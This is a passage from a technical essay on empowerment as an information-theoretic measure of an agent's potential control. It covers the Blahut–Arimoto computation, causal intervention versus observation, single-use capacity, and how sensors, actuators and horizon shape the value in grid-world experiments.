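For two actions, one can find the best weights with calculus because there is only one unknown. The grid agent's 3,125 five-step sequences each need a weight of their own. Programs usually find these weights with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut introduced in 1972. It starts from the channel table p(s|a), where a stands for a whole action sequence:

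1. Give every sequence the same weight, p(a) = 1/N, where N is the number of sequences.
2. Work out how likely each sensor state is overall: p(s) = Σₐ p(a) p(s|a).
3. For each sequence, work out how distinctive its results are: D(a) = Σₛ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)].
4. Estimate the empowerment as the average, Σₐ p(a) D(a). This is the mutual information for the current weights.
5. Multiply each weight p(a) by 2 to the power D(a), then divide all the results by their sum so that the new weights add up to 1.
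6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate hardly changes.

Sequences with distinctive results gain weight, and the others lose it. Salge and colleagues use exp instead of a power of 2 in the fifth step, so the third step must use natural logarithms. A program that combines exp with base-2 logarithms makes larger updates than the algorithm prescribes, and the usual proof of convergence doesn't cover it.

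For the channel with one reliable and one noisy action, the equal starting weights give p(s₁) = 0.75 and p(s₂) = 0.25. The first round then goes as follows:

| | Reliable action | Noisy action |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| D(a) | 0.415 | 0.208 |
| 2 to the power D(a) | 1.333 | 1.155 |
| Weight times this factor | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| New weight | 0.536 | 0.464 |

The first estimate of empowerment is 0.5 × 0.415 + 0.5 × 0.208 = 0.311 bits. The new weights give 0.317 bits. After two more rounds, the noisy action's weight has fallen to 0.426 and the estimate is 0.321 bits. Each further round moves the weight about three eighths of the remaining distance to its best value, 0.4.

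The true capacity always lies between the average of the D(a) values and the largest of them. At the start, this puts it between 0.311 and 0.415 bits, and after one round between 0.317 and 0.381. Stopping the program when these two limits are close is safer than stopping when the estimate hardly changes, because a slowly converging estimate can hardly change while it is still far from the capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used such limits to certify the capacities of their random channels.

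### Why the algorithm works and what it costs

*A Bregman Proximal Perspective on Classical and Quantum Blahut-Arimoto Algorithms* (2023) classes the method as alternating optimisation, which means improving one set of numbers while holding another fixed, and then swapping. Imagine an observer who sees the sensor reading and has to guess the action. Let g(a|s) be the probability that the observer assigns to action a after seeing s, and define

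J = Σₐ Σₛ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [g(a|s) / p(a)].

For fixed weights p(a), Bayes' rule gives the best guesses, g(a|s) = p(a) p(s|a) / p(s), and J then equals the mutual information. For fixed guesses, the best new weights are those in step 5. Each half of the round maximizes J with the other quantity held fixed, so neither half can lower J, and the mutual information never falls from one round to the next.

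The estimate can't get stuck on a lower peak, because mutual information is a concave function of the weights and so all its peaks are equally high. *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels* (2026) notes that the weights the algorithm settles on satisfy the conditions for a maximum, which are the conditions on D(a) given above. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (2026) restates Arimoto's theorem that the estimates rise steadily to the capacity.

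This works only if every starting weight is positive. The fifth step multiplies the old weight by a factor, so a weight of zero stays at zero in every later round. If a program started with all the weight on the reliable action, it would never try the noisy one and would report an empowerment of 0 bits. Equal starting weights avoid the problem. They also give a guarantee, which Nakagawa and colleagues quote from Arimoto: after N rounds, the estimate falls short of the capacity by at most

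(log₂ m − H*) / N,

where m is the number of sequences and H* is the entropy of the best weights. For the two-action example this is 0.029/N, so ten rounds are enough to get within 0.003 bits.

For most channels the error shrinks exponentially, by at least a fixed fraction in each round. Nakagawa and colleagues identify an exception, an action on the borderline of being useful, whose best weight is zero but whose D(a) equals the capacity. Its weight shrinks only in proportion to 1/N. Removing that action from the table would make convergence exponential without changing the capacity, but one doesn't usually know in advance which action it is. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm* (2024) shows that even on slow channels the method converges exponentially until it is within any fixed distance of the capacity, so the delay matters mainly when one needs very precise values.

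The number of sequences is usually a bigger obstacle than the number of rounds. With five actions, ten steps make nearly 10 million sequences. Each round goes through the whole channel table, so the computation per round is proportional to the number of sequences times the number of sensor states. For continuous sensor readings, *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* draws random sample readings for every sequence and compares them with the predictions for all the other sequences, so the computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. With five actions, each extra step multiplies it by 25.

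Mylonas and Moreno-Bote encountered this limit in their food-seeking simulation. The agent has five actions and lives on a grid of 25 cells, but its situation also includes its energy and its beliefs about two food sources, which makes about 94,000 situations in total. Each needed its own calculation over 3,125 five-step action sequences, typically with about 50 rounds, and the result for one situation did not help calculate the next. They stopped at five steps because ten would have required far too much computation, although ten would have let the agent take the more distant food source into account.

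## Potential control as opposed to control in use

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm gives every action sequence a weight, but the weights do not predict what the agent will do. Someone who never leaves a chair has the same empowerment as someone in the same position who is about to get up. Klyubin and colleagues therefore present empowerment as a measure of potential control. The argument for this has three premises:

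1. An agent influences what it senses to the extent that its later sensor states depend on its actions.
2. This dependence has to be causal: the sensor states must differ because the actions differ.
3. What an agent could do does not depend on its present habits, so one should take the largest dependence that any way of choosing actions would produce.

If all three hold, potential control is the capacity of the channel from actions to later sensor states, as long as the channel describes causes and not just correlations.

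### Observing an action and forcing it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(a) for an intervention that sets an action to a, overriding whatever would normally decide it. Let r be the world state just before the action. The probability of a later sensor state s is then one of two things:

p(s|a) = Σᵣ p(r|a) p(s|a,r), when the agent happens to choose a;

p(s|do(a)) = Σᵣ p(r) p(s|a,r), when someone forces a.

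Both lines use the same p(s|a,r) to describe how the world responds. The first line also contains p(r|a), because an action that the agent chose based on its sensor is evidence about the state it was in. A forced action gives no evidence about that state. Empowerment uses the second line, which can be written as p(s|a) when the actions are random, because the two lines then agree.

Potential control and control in use can differ greatly, as with an agent that opens an umbrella whenever it sees dark clouds. Suppose clouds appear on half of all days, and rain always follows them and never falls without them.

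| Umbrella | Chance of rain if the agent chose this | Chance of rain if someone forced this |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 0.5 |
| Closed | 0 | 0.5 |

The chosen actions share 1 bit of mutual information with the later weather, but the forced actions share none, so the agent's empowerment over the weather is zero. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an abstract version of this case, in which two variables copy the same coin toss and so have 1 bit of mutual information, although neither affects the other.

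Influence can also exist without correlation. Suppose that on cold days a room stays at 20 °C with the heater on and drops to 15 °C with it off, while on mild days it stays at 20 °C with the heater off and rises to 25 °C with it on. A perfect thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C every day. The heater is sometimes on and the temperature never changes, so the mutual information between them is zero. But on any given day, switching the heater the other way would change the temperature, so the thermostat's empowerment is 1 bit.

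In some cases, observation alone cannot reveal the causes. Ay and Polani describe two variables, one at 0 and the other at 1, that swap values at every step. This happens if each copies the other, but also if each flips its own value and ignores the other. The two systems produce the same record, but by Ay and Polani's measure, 1 bit flows from one variable to the other in the first system and none in the second. Intervening to change one value would distinguish the two systems.

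To learn what actions do, Klyubin and colleagues suggest trying them at random or working out their effects from a full model of the world. Observation alone is sometimes enough, for example in a simulation that records the whole world state at every step. But if an agent has never flipped a switch, there is no record of what flipping it does. The observed probability p(s|a) is undefined for an action that never occurs, while p(s|do(a)) is still defined because it depends on how the world works. An agent that computes its own empowerment therefore needs a model that covers actions it has not taken, and Salge and colleagues note that errors in this model can distort the result.

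Intervention is still needed when the agent takes several actions, even if the starting state is known. Suppose the agent starts under a clear sky, clouds sometimes gather by chance after its first action, and it opens its umbrella when they do. Its action sequence then predicts rain, even though every trial began in the same state. The intervention has to set the whole sequence independently of anything that happens along the way.

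### A random source in place of the controller

Ay and Polani suggest tracing information through a system by injecting noise that is unrelated to anything else in it. If something shares information with the noise, that information must have come from the noise. One can trace a river's water in the same way, by adding a dye that does not occur in the river and looking for it downstream.

Klyubin and colleagues applied this to the "empty shell" of an agent without its controller. In their diagram, a single random source Z drives all n actions, so it can coordinate them. The agent on a line needed such coordination to reach its three end points equally often. They call the resulting distributions "free will" distributions because nothing else in the system determines them.

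The comparison with dye has a limit. A little dye hardly disturbs a river, so it shows how the water was already flowing. Flows of information do not simply add up, and injected noise can change the flow that one wanted to measure. Ay and Polani therefore define the actual information flow differently, without adding noise. They take the causal channel and weight each action by how often it currently occurs:

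I(A→S) = Σₐ p(a) Σₛ p(s|do(a)) log₂ [p(s|do(a)) / Σₐ′ p(a′) p(s|do(a′))].

Empowerment is the maximum of the same expression over all choices of p(a). It avoids disturbing the controller by leaving it out of the calculation.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure causal influence in general. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) proposes several postulates that a measure of causal strength should satisfy, and argues that information flow violates them even in networks of three or fewer variables. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) later proposed a new version of mutual information tied more closely to the underlying channel. The dispute seems less serious for empowerment than for networks with several simultaneous causes, because only the random source drives the actions.

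### Three kinds of behaviour at a fork

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right, and its sensor reports exactly where it is. Going left leads to a dead end, where both actions leave the agent in place. Going right leads to a junction, where the two actions lead to different rooms. One-step empowerment is 1 bit at the fork, 0 bits in the dead end and 1 bit at the junction.

| Behaviour at the fork | Chance of going right | Actual information flow | Empowerment at the fork | Expected empowerment one step later |
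|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Follows the capacity-achieving distribution | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Seeks empowered states | 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An agent that always goes left, like one that always sets its lamp switch to "on", has zero actual influence. Its potential influence is still the full 1 bit, because going right would take it somewhere else.

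The capacity-achieving distribution is a fair coin toss. It makes the agent's position as informative as possible, but an agent that followed it would walk into the dead end half the time. An agent that seeks empowered states picks the action whose next state has the highest empowerment, so it always goes right. Its information flow at the fork is therefore zero, the same as for the agent that always goes left.

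Salge and colleagues warn against confusing the action distribution that achieves the channel capacity with the behaviour of an agent driven by empowerment. Such an agent calculates what it could do from each state without then doing it. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain that empowerment indicates which state would be good to be in, not which action would be good to take.

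An agent can be competent even when its information flow in use is low. The perfect thermostat always takes the one right action for the day, so its flow on any given day is zero. A heater that switched on and off at random would have a flow of 1 bit but keep the room at the wrong temperature half the time.

### Measures that depend on the policy

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. Several recent papers measure, under different names, the influence a particular policy produces. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* uses "on-policy empowerment" for the mutual information between the action and the next state when the agent follows its present policy from a known state. This can't exceed empowerment, which depends only on the state, the world and the available actions. Training can change the policy or bring the agent to a different state, but it can't raise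 a state's empowerment if the dynamics and available actions are fixed.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, cover both potential control and control in use with one definition. They take the maximum influence of any agent in a chosen set, where an "agent" is a complete rule for acting. The result is the influence of an agent's actual behaviour if the set contains only that agent, and the full potential if the set contains every possible agent. They quote Philippe Capdepuy, who wrote in his 2011 doctoral thesis that empowerment, "because it is defined as a capacity, is a potential quantity".

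Between these extremes, the set of policies can reflect the limits of a body, a memory or a computer. On the open grid, an agent with five actions has 5.93 bits of empowerment over five steps. If its controller can only pick one action and repeat it, the agent can end in just five cells, which are its starting cell and the cell five steps away in each direction. Its empowerment relative to that set of policies is 2.32 bits. What an agent "could" do, in the third premise, can therefore reasonably mean what its body allows, which here is reaching 61 cells, or what its controller allows, which is reaching five. Klyubin and colleagues use the first meaning. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explicitly does the same, treating empowerment as a property of the interface between a body and its environment and not as a score for any particular controller.

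The choice between potential control and control in use also affects how to interpret a theorem by Abel and colleagues. They define an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its actions, and prove that a given agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same stretch of time cannot add up to more than a fixed limit. The limit depends on how many signals the agent and its environment exchange and how many values each signal can take. An agent whose plasticity reaches this limit has no empowerment. The result concerns the influence in use under one agent's behaviour. Replacing the controller could raise that influence to its maximum without changing the body's capacity.

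Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend the comparison to a person pursuing a goal. An observer who watches what happens can learn no more about the goal than the person's actions convey, and the actions can convey no more than the capacity. The researchers stress that the behaviour that attains the capacity is a way to score a state, not a model of what the person will do. A person could have a large capacity and still act in ways that reveal nothing about what they want.

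In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues call the capacity "potential empowerment" and the information that particular policies produce "effective empowerment". They compare an agent to a hiker, who keeps many trails available by climbing to a peak and staying there, and uses that choice by walking down one of them. They also separate the policy that climbs to the peak from the policies that descend, as in the example of the fork.

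In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) turn this separation into a learning method. They train a set of "skills", which are policies that react to what the agent observes, so that the outcome reveals which skill was running. The information these skills produce is a lower bound on the potential empowerment of their starting state. A separate seeking policy learns to reach states where this bound is high. In one simulation, a four-legged robot shares an arena with a ball, and only the ball's position counts towards empowerment. The seeking policy walks to the ball and stays near it, and the skills kick the ball in different directions. In Crafter, a game of gathering and building, the seeking policy collects materials and makes tools, and the skills then use them. The agent unlocks 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run without any reward for them, compared with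 about 5.5 for the best earlier method of exploration without external rewards.

The seeking policy and the skills had to learn together. Each training episode began with the seeking policy and then switched to a skill, which tested how much the agent could do from the state it had reached. When the team trained them separately, the seeking policy no longer reliably found the centre of an arena or the blocks in a building task. The empowerment estimate lies between potential control and control in use, because it includes only what the skills have learned to do. When the estimate rises during training, the agent may have found a better state or learned to do more from the same one.

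### The objection that an agent acts only once

*The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel*, by Shannon, describes capacity as a rate that codes approach as they grow longer. An agent, however, usually acts once from a given state and then ends up in another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the practical interpretation of empowerment concerns repeated uses of the channel. A whole sequence of n actions counts as one use, so for repeated uses the agent would have to return to the same starting state many times and interpret all the readings together.

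The difference shows up in a ring of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent has five actions, one for each cell, and each action lands it in its own cell or the next one with equal chance. After cell 4 comes cell 0. Someone who knows the action is still uncertain between two cells, so H(S|A) = 1 bit. If the agent uses all five actions equally often, all five cells are equally likely, which is the most varied result possible. The capacity is

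C = log₂ 5 − 1 = log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 bits.

But neighbouring actions can land in the same cell, so the action cannot always be inferred from the cell. To avoid this ambiguity, the agent must use only actions that are not neighbours, and on a ring of five it can choose at most two, such as 0 and 2. The agent therefore has only 1 bit of error-free choice in a single try.

Shannon used this ring to show that repetition can help even when no errors are allowed. *The Shannon Capacity of a Graph* (2013) describes it as a bad telephone line on which P sounds like B, B like V, V like D, D like T and T like P. An agent that uses only actions 0 and 2 has four distinguishable pairs of actions over two tries. Shannon found five: 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43. In any two of these pairs, the first actions or the second actions are different and not neighbours. This gives ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits per try, and László Lovász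 proved in 1979 that no longer code does better. Higher rates, up to 1.32 bits, require accepting some errors.

One reply is that mutual information also has a meaning for a single use. An observer who thinks all five actions equally likely has 2.32 bits of uncertainty about which one the agent took. Seeing the cell leaves 1 bit, so a single reading removes 1.32 bits. The observer's chance of guessing the action also rises from 1/5 to 1/2, a factor of 2.5, whose logarithm is the capacity. That match comes from the symmetry of the ring. For the switch that works nine times in ten, the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a factor of 1.8, and log₂ 1.8 is 0.85 bits, while the capacity is 0.53 bits. The reply shows that capacity measures how strongly a single reading can depend on the action, but not that the agent can choose among 2.5 results.

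One could instead use Shannon's zero-error capacity, which counts only the actions that an observer can tell apart with certainty. In a deterministic world this gives the same answer as empowerment, but it is very sensitive to noise because it depends only on which actions can produce the same result, not on how often they do. A switch that fails once in a million times would score 0 bits, because each position could produce either result. Its ordinary channel capacity is 0.99998 bits, which describes the switch much better.

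A compromise is to accept a stated rate of error. If the agent picks equally often from a well-chosen set of actions in the ring, an observer can identify its choice in a single try with these chances:

| Number of actions in the set | Chance of identifying the action |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 50% |

The number of options the agent now has depends on how much reliability one requires. It has three if each must work at least 80% of the time, but only two if the requirement is 90%. Capacity is easier to apply to every body and world because it needs no such threshold, but it doesn't measure how reliable a single choice will be.

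A defender could also say that empowerment only has to rank states, so the exact meaning of 1.32 bits doesn't matter. This works well for the ring, which has a higher capacity than the 1 bit of a perfect switch and lets the agent do everything the switch allows by using only actions 0 and 2. But the ranking can also favour options that are unreliable in a single try. The sixteen options with a 25% risk of death rank above a fully reliable choice among seven results, although no two of the sixteen can be distinguished with certainty.

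## How sensors and actuators set the value

Most of the examples so far gave the agent a sensor that showed every result of its actions, but real sensors miss many results. Two agents in the same place with the same actions can differ in empowerment because one senses more.

### Why the channel ends at the agent's own sensor

An agent's empowerment depends on where the channel ends. For example, a reader might be able to turn a page with the left hand, turn it with the right hand or leave it alone. If the channel ends at the page number, the reader can choose between two results, which gives 1 bit. If it also includes the feeling in the hands, there are three results, or 1.58 bits. An observer with electrodes on the reader's muscles could distinguish even more results. Klyubin and colleagues chose to end the channel at the agent's own sensors, so that the value does not depend on anyone else's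 instruments.

The same rule applies to the patient whose neuron a surgeon can see firing. The patient may have 1 bit of control over the surgeon's recording, but that bit counts towards the patient's empowerment only if the patient can perceive the result. The surgeon could make it count by turning the screen towards the patient, without any change to the patient's brain or muscles.

Empowerment is therefore relative to an agent. The practical advantage is that an agent can in principle calculate it from its own actions, readings and model of the world, which Salge and colleagues require of any motive that an animal or robot is supposed to act on. The drawback is that empowerment can greatly underestimate how much an agent affects others. Someone who can open a distant dam by pressing a button, but never learns whether it opened, has no empowerment over the valley below.

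Control engineers assess separately whether a system's inputs can steer its state (controllability) and whether its outputs reveal that state (observability). In their review, Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a combined measure of the two. The two engineering measures count dimensions, so they give whole numbers, whereas empowerment can take any value from zero upwards.

### A coarser sensor can never raise empowerment

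In the perception-action loop, an action can reach a later sensor reading only through the world. Let A be the action sequence, R the world state after the last action and S the reading of that state. One can split the information that A shares with R and S together in two ways:

I(A;R,S) = I(A;R) + I(A;S|R) = I(A;S) + I(A;R|S).

The term I(A;S|R) is what the reading adds about the actions for someone who already knows the world state. It is zero, because the reading depends only on that state and perhaps on some noise in the sensor. Therefore

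I(A;S) = I(A;R) − I(A;R|S) ≤ I(A;R).

The sensor reading S depends on the agent's actions only through the world state R, so the actions cannot share more information with S than with R. This is the data-processing inequality, and it holds for every probability distribution over actions. The distribution that gives the most information about S gives at least as much about R, and another distribution may give more, so empowerment over the sensor cannot exceed empowerment over the full world state. The same argument applies if R is the reading of a fine sensor and S is a coarser version of it. Merging, blurring or dropping readings therefore cannot raise empowerment and may lower it.

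For a deterministic world, Csaky proves the inequality by counting. Each final world state produces one reading, so there cannot be more readings than states, and the numbers are equal only if no two reachable states produce the same reading. Csaky also shows that the loss is at most the largest uncertainty about the final state that could remain after reading the sensor, over all ways of choosing the actions. On the open grid, a sensor that reports only the column loses 2.47 of the 5.93 bits available over five steps. The bound on this loss is log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits, because the agent could spread its final position over eleven cells in a single column.

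In a noisy world, a sensor can merge many states without lowering empowerment. One agent described earlier had a button that lit one of a hundred coloured lamps at random. A sensor that reported only "coloured" would cut its possible readings from 102 to 3, but empowerment would stay at log₂ 3, because the agent had no control over which colour appeared.

The inequality requires the actions to pass through R. Csaky considers an agent that writes directly to the register holding its own observations. Such an agent could have high empowerment over its readings but none over anything outside the register, so one has to exclude direct writes or count the register as part of the world.

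### Sensing what one cannot influence

In some early studies, the sensor captures the whole world state. Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment then measures the agent's influence on the whole world rather than on the part it can perceive. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) represent the choice of sensor as a matrix C that turns the future state X into a sensed output Y = CX. The identity matrix keeps the full state, and other matrices pick out parts of it, such as the angle of a pendulum.

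A sensor for something the agent cannot influence may be removable without loss. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) analyses a small world whose state has two features, only one of which responds to actions. Changing the other feature does not affect which actions empowerment selects. Salge and colleagues likewise suggest that one can safely ignore whatever the agent cannot influence.

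Sensing a feature the agent can't control adds nothing to its empowerment if that feature plays no part in what the actions do, but otherwise it can increase empowerment. Suppose a lamp ends up in the opposite state from the one its switch selects one time in ten. An agent that senses only the lamp has an empowerment of 0.531 bits. If a second sensor shows after each try whether the switch failed, the two readings together always reveal which position the agent chose, so its empowerment rises to 1 bit even though it can't influence the failures.

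### The box experiment

Klyubin and colleagues tested the effect of sensing by placing a box in one cell of the open grid. In one version the box was fixed, and an agent that tried to enter its cell stayed where it was. In the other, the agent could push the box one cell ahead by walking into it. For each version they compared an agent that sensed only its own position with one that also sensed the position of the box. These are the ranges of five-step empowerment over all starting cells:

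| | Senses only itself | Also senses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

This world is deterministic, so each value is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable end states. Without a box there are 61. If a fixed box is in the cell immediately to the agent's right, the agent can't enter that cell. Going around the box takes two extra moves, so the agent also can't reach the cells four and five places to the right. That leaves 58 cells, and log₂ 58 = 5.86 bits. If the box is in a different row and column from the agent, other paths of the same length lead around it. The agent then loses only the box's own cell, which leaves 60 cells, or 5.91 bits. A box more than five steps away makes no difference.

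Adding a sensor for the fixed box doesn't increase empowerment, because the box is in the same place after every action sequence and the agent's 58 possible positions still produce 58 different readings. Even without that sensor, an agent that knew the probabilities p(s|a) for the open grid could infer from its own movements that something was in the way, because a fixed box changes those probabilities.

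An agent that can push the box but not sense it has an empowerment of 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as if there were no box. The box never stops the agent, so it can still reach all 61 cells, and moving the box has no effect on the agent's sensor readings.

Once the agent senses the pushable box as well, one final cell can correspond to several end states. Two steps are enough to see this by hand. Suppose again that the box is directly to the agent's right. The agent can reach 13 cells, and in three of them the box may be in either of two places:

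- In the starting cell, the agent may have stayed put, or it may have pushed the box and stepped back.
- In the cell diagonally up and to the right, it may have gone up and then right, leaving the box alone, or right and then up, pushing it.
- The cell diagonally down and to the right works in the same way.

The agent and the box can end up in 16 combinations of positions, so two-step empowerment rises from 3.70 to 4 bits. Over five steps, the best starting cell gives 7.79 bits, or about 220 combinations, an average of between three and four box positions for each cell where the agent can finish. From cells too far from the box to push it, the value falls back to 5.93 bits.

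Sensing the box lets the agent tell apart world states that its actions could already produce, but, as Salge and colleagues note, it does not let the agent produce any more of them. Both agents with a pushable box have the same empowerment over the full world state. For the agent that cannot sense the box, empowerment measured through its sensors is up to 1.86 bits lower than that.

The sensor also changes which places rank highest. An agent that moved towards higher empowerment would tend to stay away from a fixed box and approach a pushable one that it could sense. If it could push the box but not sense it, all places would have the same value, so empowerment would give it no reason to move. Klyubin and colleagues took the experiment as a sign that empowerment finds "intuitively interesting places". It does pick out the pushable box without special instruction, but only if the agent's sensor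 registers the box.

### Evolving a sensor for a fixed body

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues studied which sensor would give an agent the most empowerment, using an infinite grid with a source that emits a signal. The signal's strength is 1/d² at distance d from the source, and 2 at the source itself. The agent has the usual five actions. Its sensor is a set of sampling points in fixed positions around it, and the reading is which point has the strongest signal, with ties broken at random.

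The team then used an evolutionary search to look for the best layout. Each layout could have at most 20 sampling points within a 21-by-21-cell square centred on the agent. A layout's score was its four-step empowerment minus a penalty per point, given as 0.001 bits in the team's 2008 paper. Each run began with five random layouts. In every generation, the best five produced offspring with points added or removed, and the best five of parents and offspring survived. The team ran at least ten searches of 1,000 generations each for every starting position.

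| Starting cell, with the source at (0, 0) | Best empowerment | Equivalent number of reliable readings |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.322 bits | 20 |
| (10, 0) | 4.322 bits | 20 |
| (10, 10) | 3.907 bits | 15 |
| (20, 0) | 3.248 bits | 9.5 |
| (20, 10) | 2.858 bits | 7.25 |
| (20, 20) | 2.807 bits | 7 |

The agent can reach 41 cells in four steps, so a perfect position sensor would give log₂ 41 ≈ 5.36 bits. The first two values are lower because a sensor with 20 points has only 20 readings, which can carry at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.322 bits. The fractions in the last column come from the random choice between tied points.

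Near the source, the best sensors were clusters of points covering the place where the source would be. The signal is always strongest at the point that lies on the source, and that point changes as the agent moves, so the reading reveals how far the agent has moved and in which direction. Far from the source, the best sensors reported only the direction of the source.

In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues repeated the search for starting cells at every distance from 0 to 20 to see where one design replaced the other. Clusters were best up to a distance of 11 cells. From 12 cells on, the best layout was a thin arc centred roughly on the source. Arcs also appeared among the candidates at shorter distances, but had lower empowerment than the clusters. The team compares the sudden switch to a phase transition, such as the freezing of water. The switch probably happened at 12 cells because of the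 size of the square. Sampling points can be at most ten cells to the agent's left or right, so at 12 cells the agent must walk at least two cells towards the source before a point can land on it.

The search had no separate category for "position sensor" or "direction sensor", so the change of type came from the score alone. A single principle could therefore plausibly favour different senses in different habitats. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal with eyes that lives in complete darkness. If eyes take resources to maintain, selection for empowerment would remove them. If the animal can also produce a flash that its eyes can see, selection would keep both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash has no practical use.

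The simulations can't show that natural selection favours empowerment, because the programmers included empowerment in the score. In their review, Salge and colleagues propose a better test, which is evolving agents for some other objective and checking whether their empowerment also rises.

### Why evolved actuators varied more

In the companion experiment, Klyubin and colleagues fixed the sensor and evolved the actuator. The sensor had 16 readings, which gave a rough direction to the source. The search could choose up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells horizontally and four vertically. When the agent started at (0, 0), (10, 0) or (10, 10), the best actuators reached 4 bits, the most that 16 readings allow, with four actions. From the three more distant cells, they reached 2.807 bits, or seven readings, with two or three actions. The agent could not reach the other side of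 the source in four jumps, so further actions would have enlarged the actuator without adding readings. When the team allowed longer jumps, four actions were enough for 4 bits from all six cells.

Repeated runs produced very different sets of actions with identical empowerment, and the sets of actions varied much more than the sensors did. The 2008 paper attributes this to the agent's ability to choose its own actions, which lets it make up for an awkward set of jumps by combining them differently. A sensor has to pick up information in whatever form it arrives, so its points must be in the right places.

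The number of combinations supports this explanation. Four different jumps, used in any mixture over four steps, can lead to as many as 35 cells, and the agent needs only one cell for each of 16 readings. But a similar surplus existed in part of the sensor experiment, where the agent could reach 41 cells near the source and needed to distinguish only 20. Repeated runs there also gave different layouts with the same empowerment, while the layouts for (10, 10) and the more distant cells hardly changed. Some of the contrast may therefore come from how tightly each task constrained the design, not from a general difference between sensing and acting. Klyubin and colleagues also expect real actuators to vary less than their simulated ones, because limbs and muscles have mechanical limits and use a lot of energy.

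### Does choosing the sensor choose the answer?

In the box experiment, adding one sensor changed the map of empowerment from flat to peaked at the box. A critic can object that this makes empowerment less task-independent than it looks. A designer who wants an agent to play with boxes can give it a box sensor instead of rewarding it for playing with them, with much the same effect.

When Ji and colleagues trained agents to seek empowerment in the game Crafter, they counted only the agent's inventory as the outcome. If they had included health, hunger and thirst, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to set these levels precisely, including by damaging its own health. They also simulated a four-legged robot with a ball, counting all 42 variables that describe the robot and the ball in one version and only the ball's position in another. The agent still received the full observation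 when choosing its actions. They restricted which changes counted to stop the agent from gaining empowerment over "controllable but meaningless variables".

Shah and colleagues expect different sensors to produce different kinds of group behaviour as well. They simulated a flock of 125 agents, each of which maximised empowerment over its own heading, and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner (2019), each agent tried to keep many different future views of its neighbours within reach, and the flock stayed together and flew the same way. The two models differ in other respects too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sensor.

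A designer still has to choose which sensors to count, even if the agent can sense everything. Csaky describes an agent that can either inspect a hidden 4-bit quantity, which it will need later, or set an unrelated 8-bit variable to any value. An agent that maximises empowerment over all its final observations sets the variable, because that gives it 8 bits of empowerment. It then succeeds at the later task 6.2% of the time, the same as guessing one of 16 possibilities.

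An even richer sensor can remove all differences in empowerment between places. If the agent also senses a record of every action it has taken, each action sequence produces a different reading. With five actions and five steps, empowerment is then 11.61 bits both in the open and in a dead end. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who knew and could do so much that they had to act through limited human fighters to take any meaningful part in the Trojan War.

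The usual reply is that a sensor is part of the agent's body, not a setting that someone adjusts to get a result. Klyubin and colleagues describe a body by two mechanisms: how the world state produces sensor readings, and how actions change the world state. Once these are fixed, along with their resolution and the horizon, the same formula applies to every agent. This reply is strong for a bat or a bacterium, because nobody chose its sensors to produce a particular empowerment value, and a measure of what an animal can perceive and do should depend on its senses.

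The reply is weaker for artificial agents, whose designers often count only some of what the body senses. In a simulated world of blocks, Salge and colleagues let the agent use all its sensors to determine its present situation but counted only its final location as the outcome. They present such selection as a way to focus empowerment on one aspect of the world. That is a reasonable use of the measure, but the agent's body can't justify this choice, because it senses more than the calculation includes. Even for an animal, someone has to decide whether "sensor" means the receptors in the eye or the signals that reach the brain, and how finely to divide its states.

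Choosing a sensor still specifies much less than an ordinary reward does. In the version that counted only the ball's position, Ji and colleagues determined that the robot would try to control that position, but they did not specify where the ball should go.

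## How the time horizon changes the value

Empowerment also depends on the horizon n, the number of actions the agent takes before it reads its sensor. On the open grid, a longer horizon raises the value by the same amount everywhere. In a world with walls, doors or traps, it can also change which places rank highest.

### A ten-by-ten maze

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for every cell of a 10 × 10 maze with walls between some of the cells. The agent has the same five actions and position sensor as on the open grid, so its empowerment is again the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach. The team published the ranges in bits, and the cell counts follow from them:

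| Steps | Lowest and highest empowerment | Cells reached | Cells reached on an open grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2.32 bits | 2 to 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 to 3.70 bits | 3 to 13 | 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 to 5.52 bits | 11 to 46 | 61 |
| 10 | 4.50 to 6.41 bits | 22 or 23 to 85 | 221 |

The figure of 4.50 bits is slightly off, since 22 cells would give 4.46 bits and 23 would give 4.52.

The one-step map reflects only the walls that touch each cell. A cell with walls on three sides has an empowerment of 1 bit, and a cell with none has 2.32 bits. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent in a small closed room can have the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field if the walls are just out of its reach. At two steps, the lowest-empowerment cells are dead ends from which the agent can get only one or two cells away.

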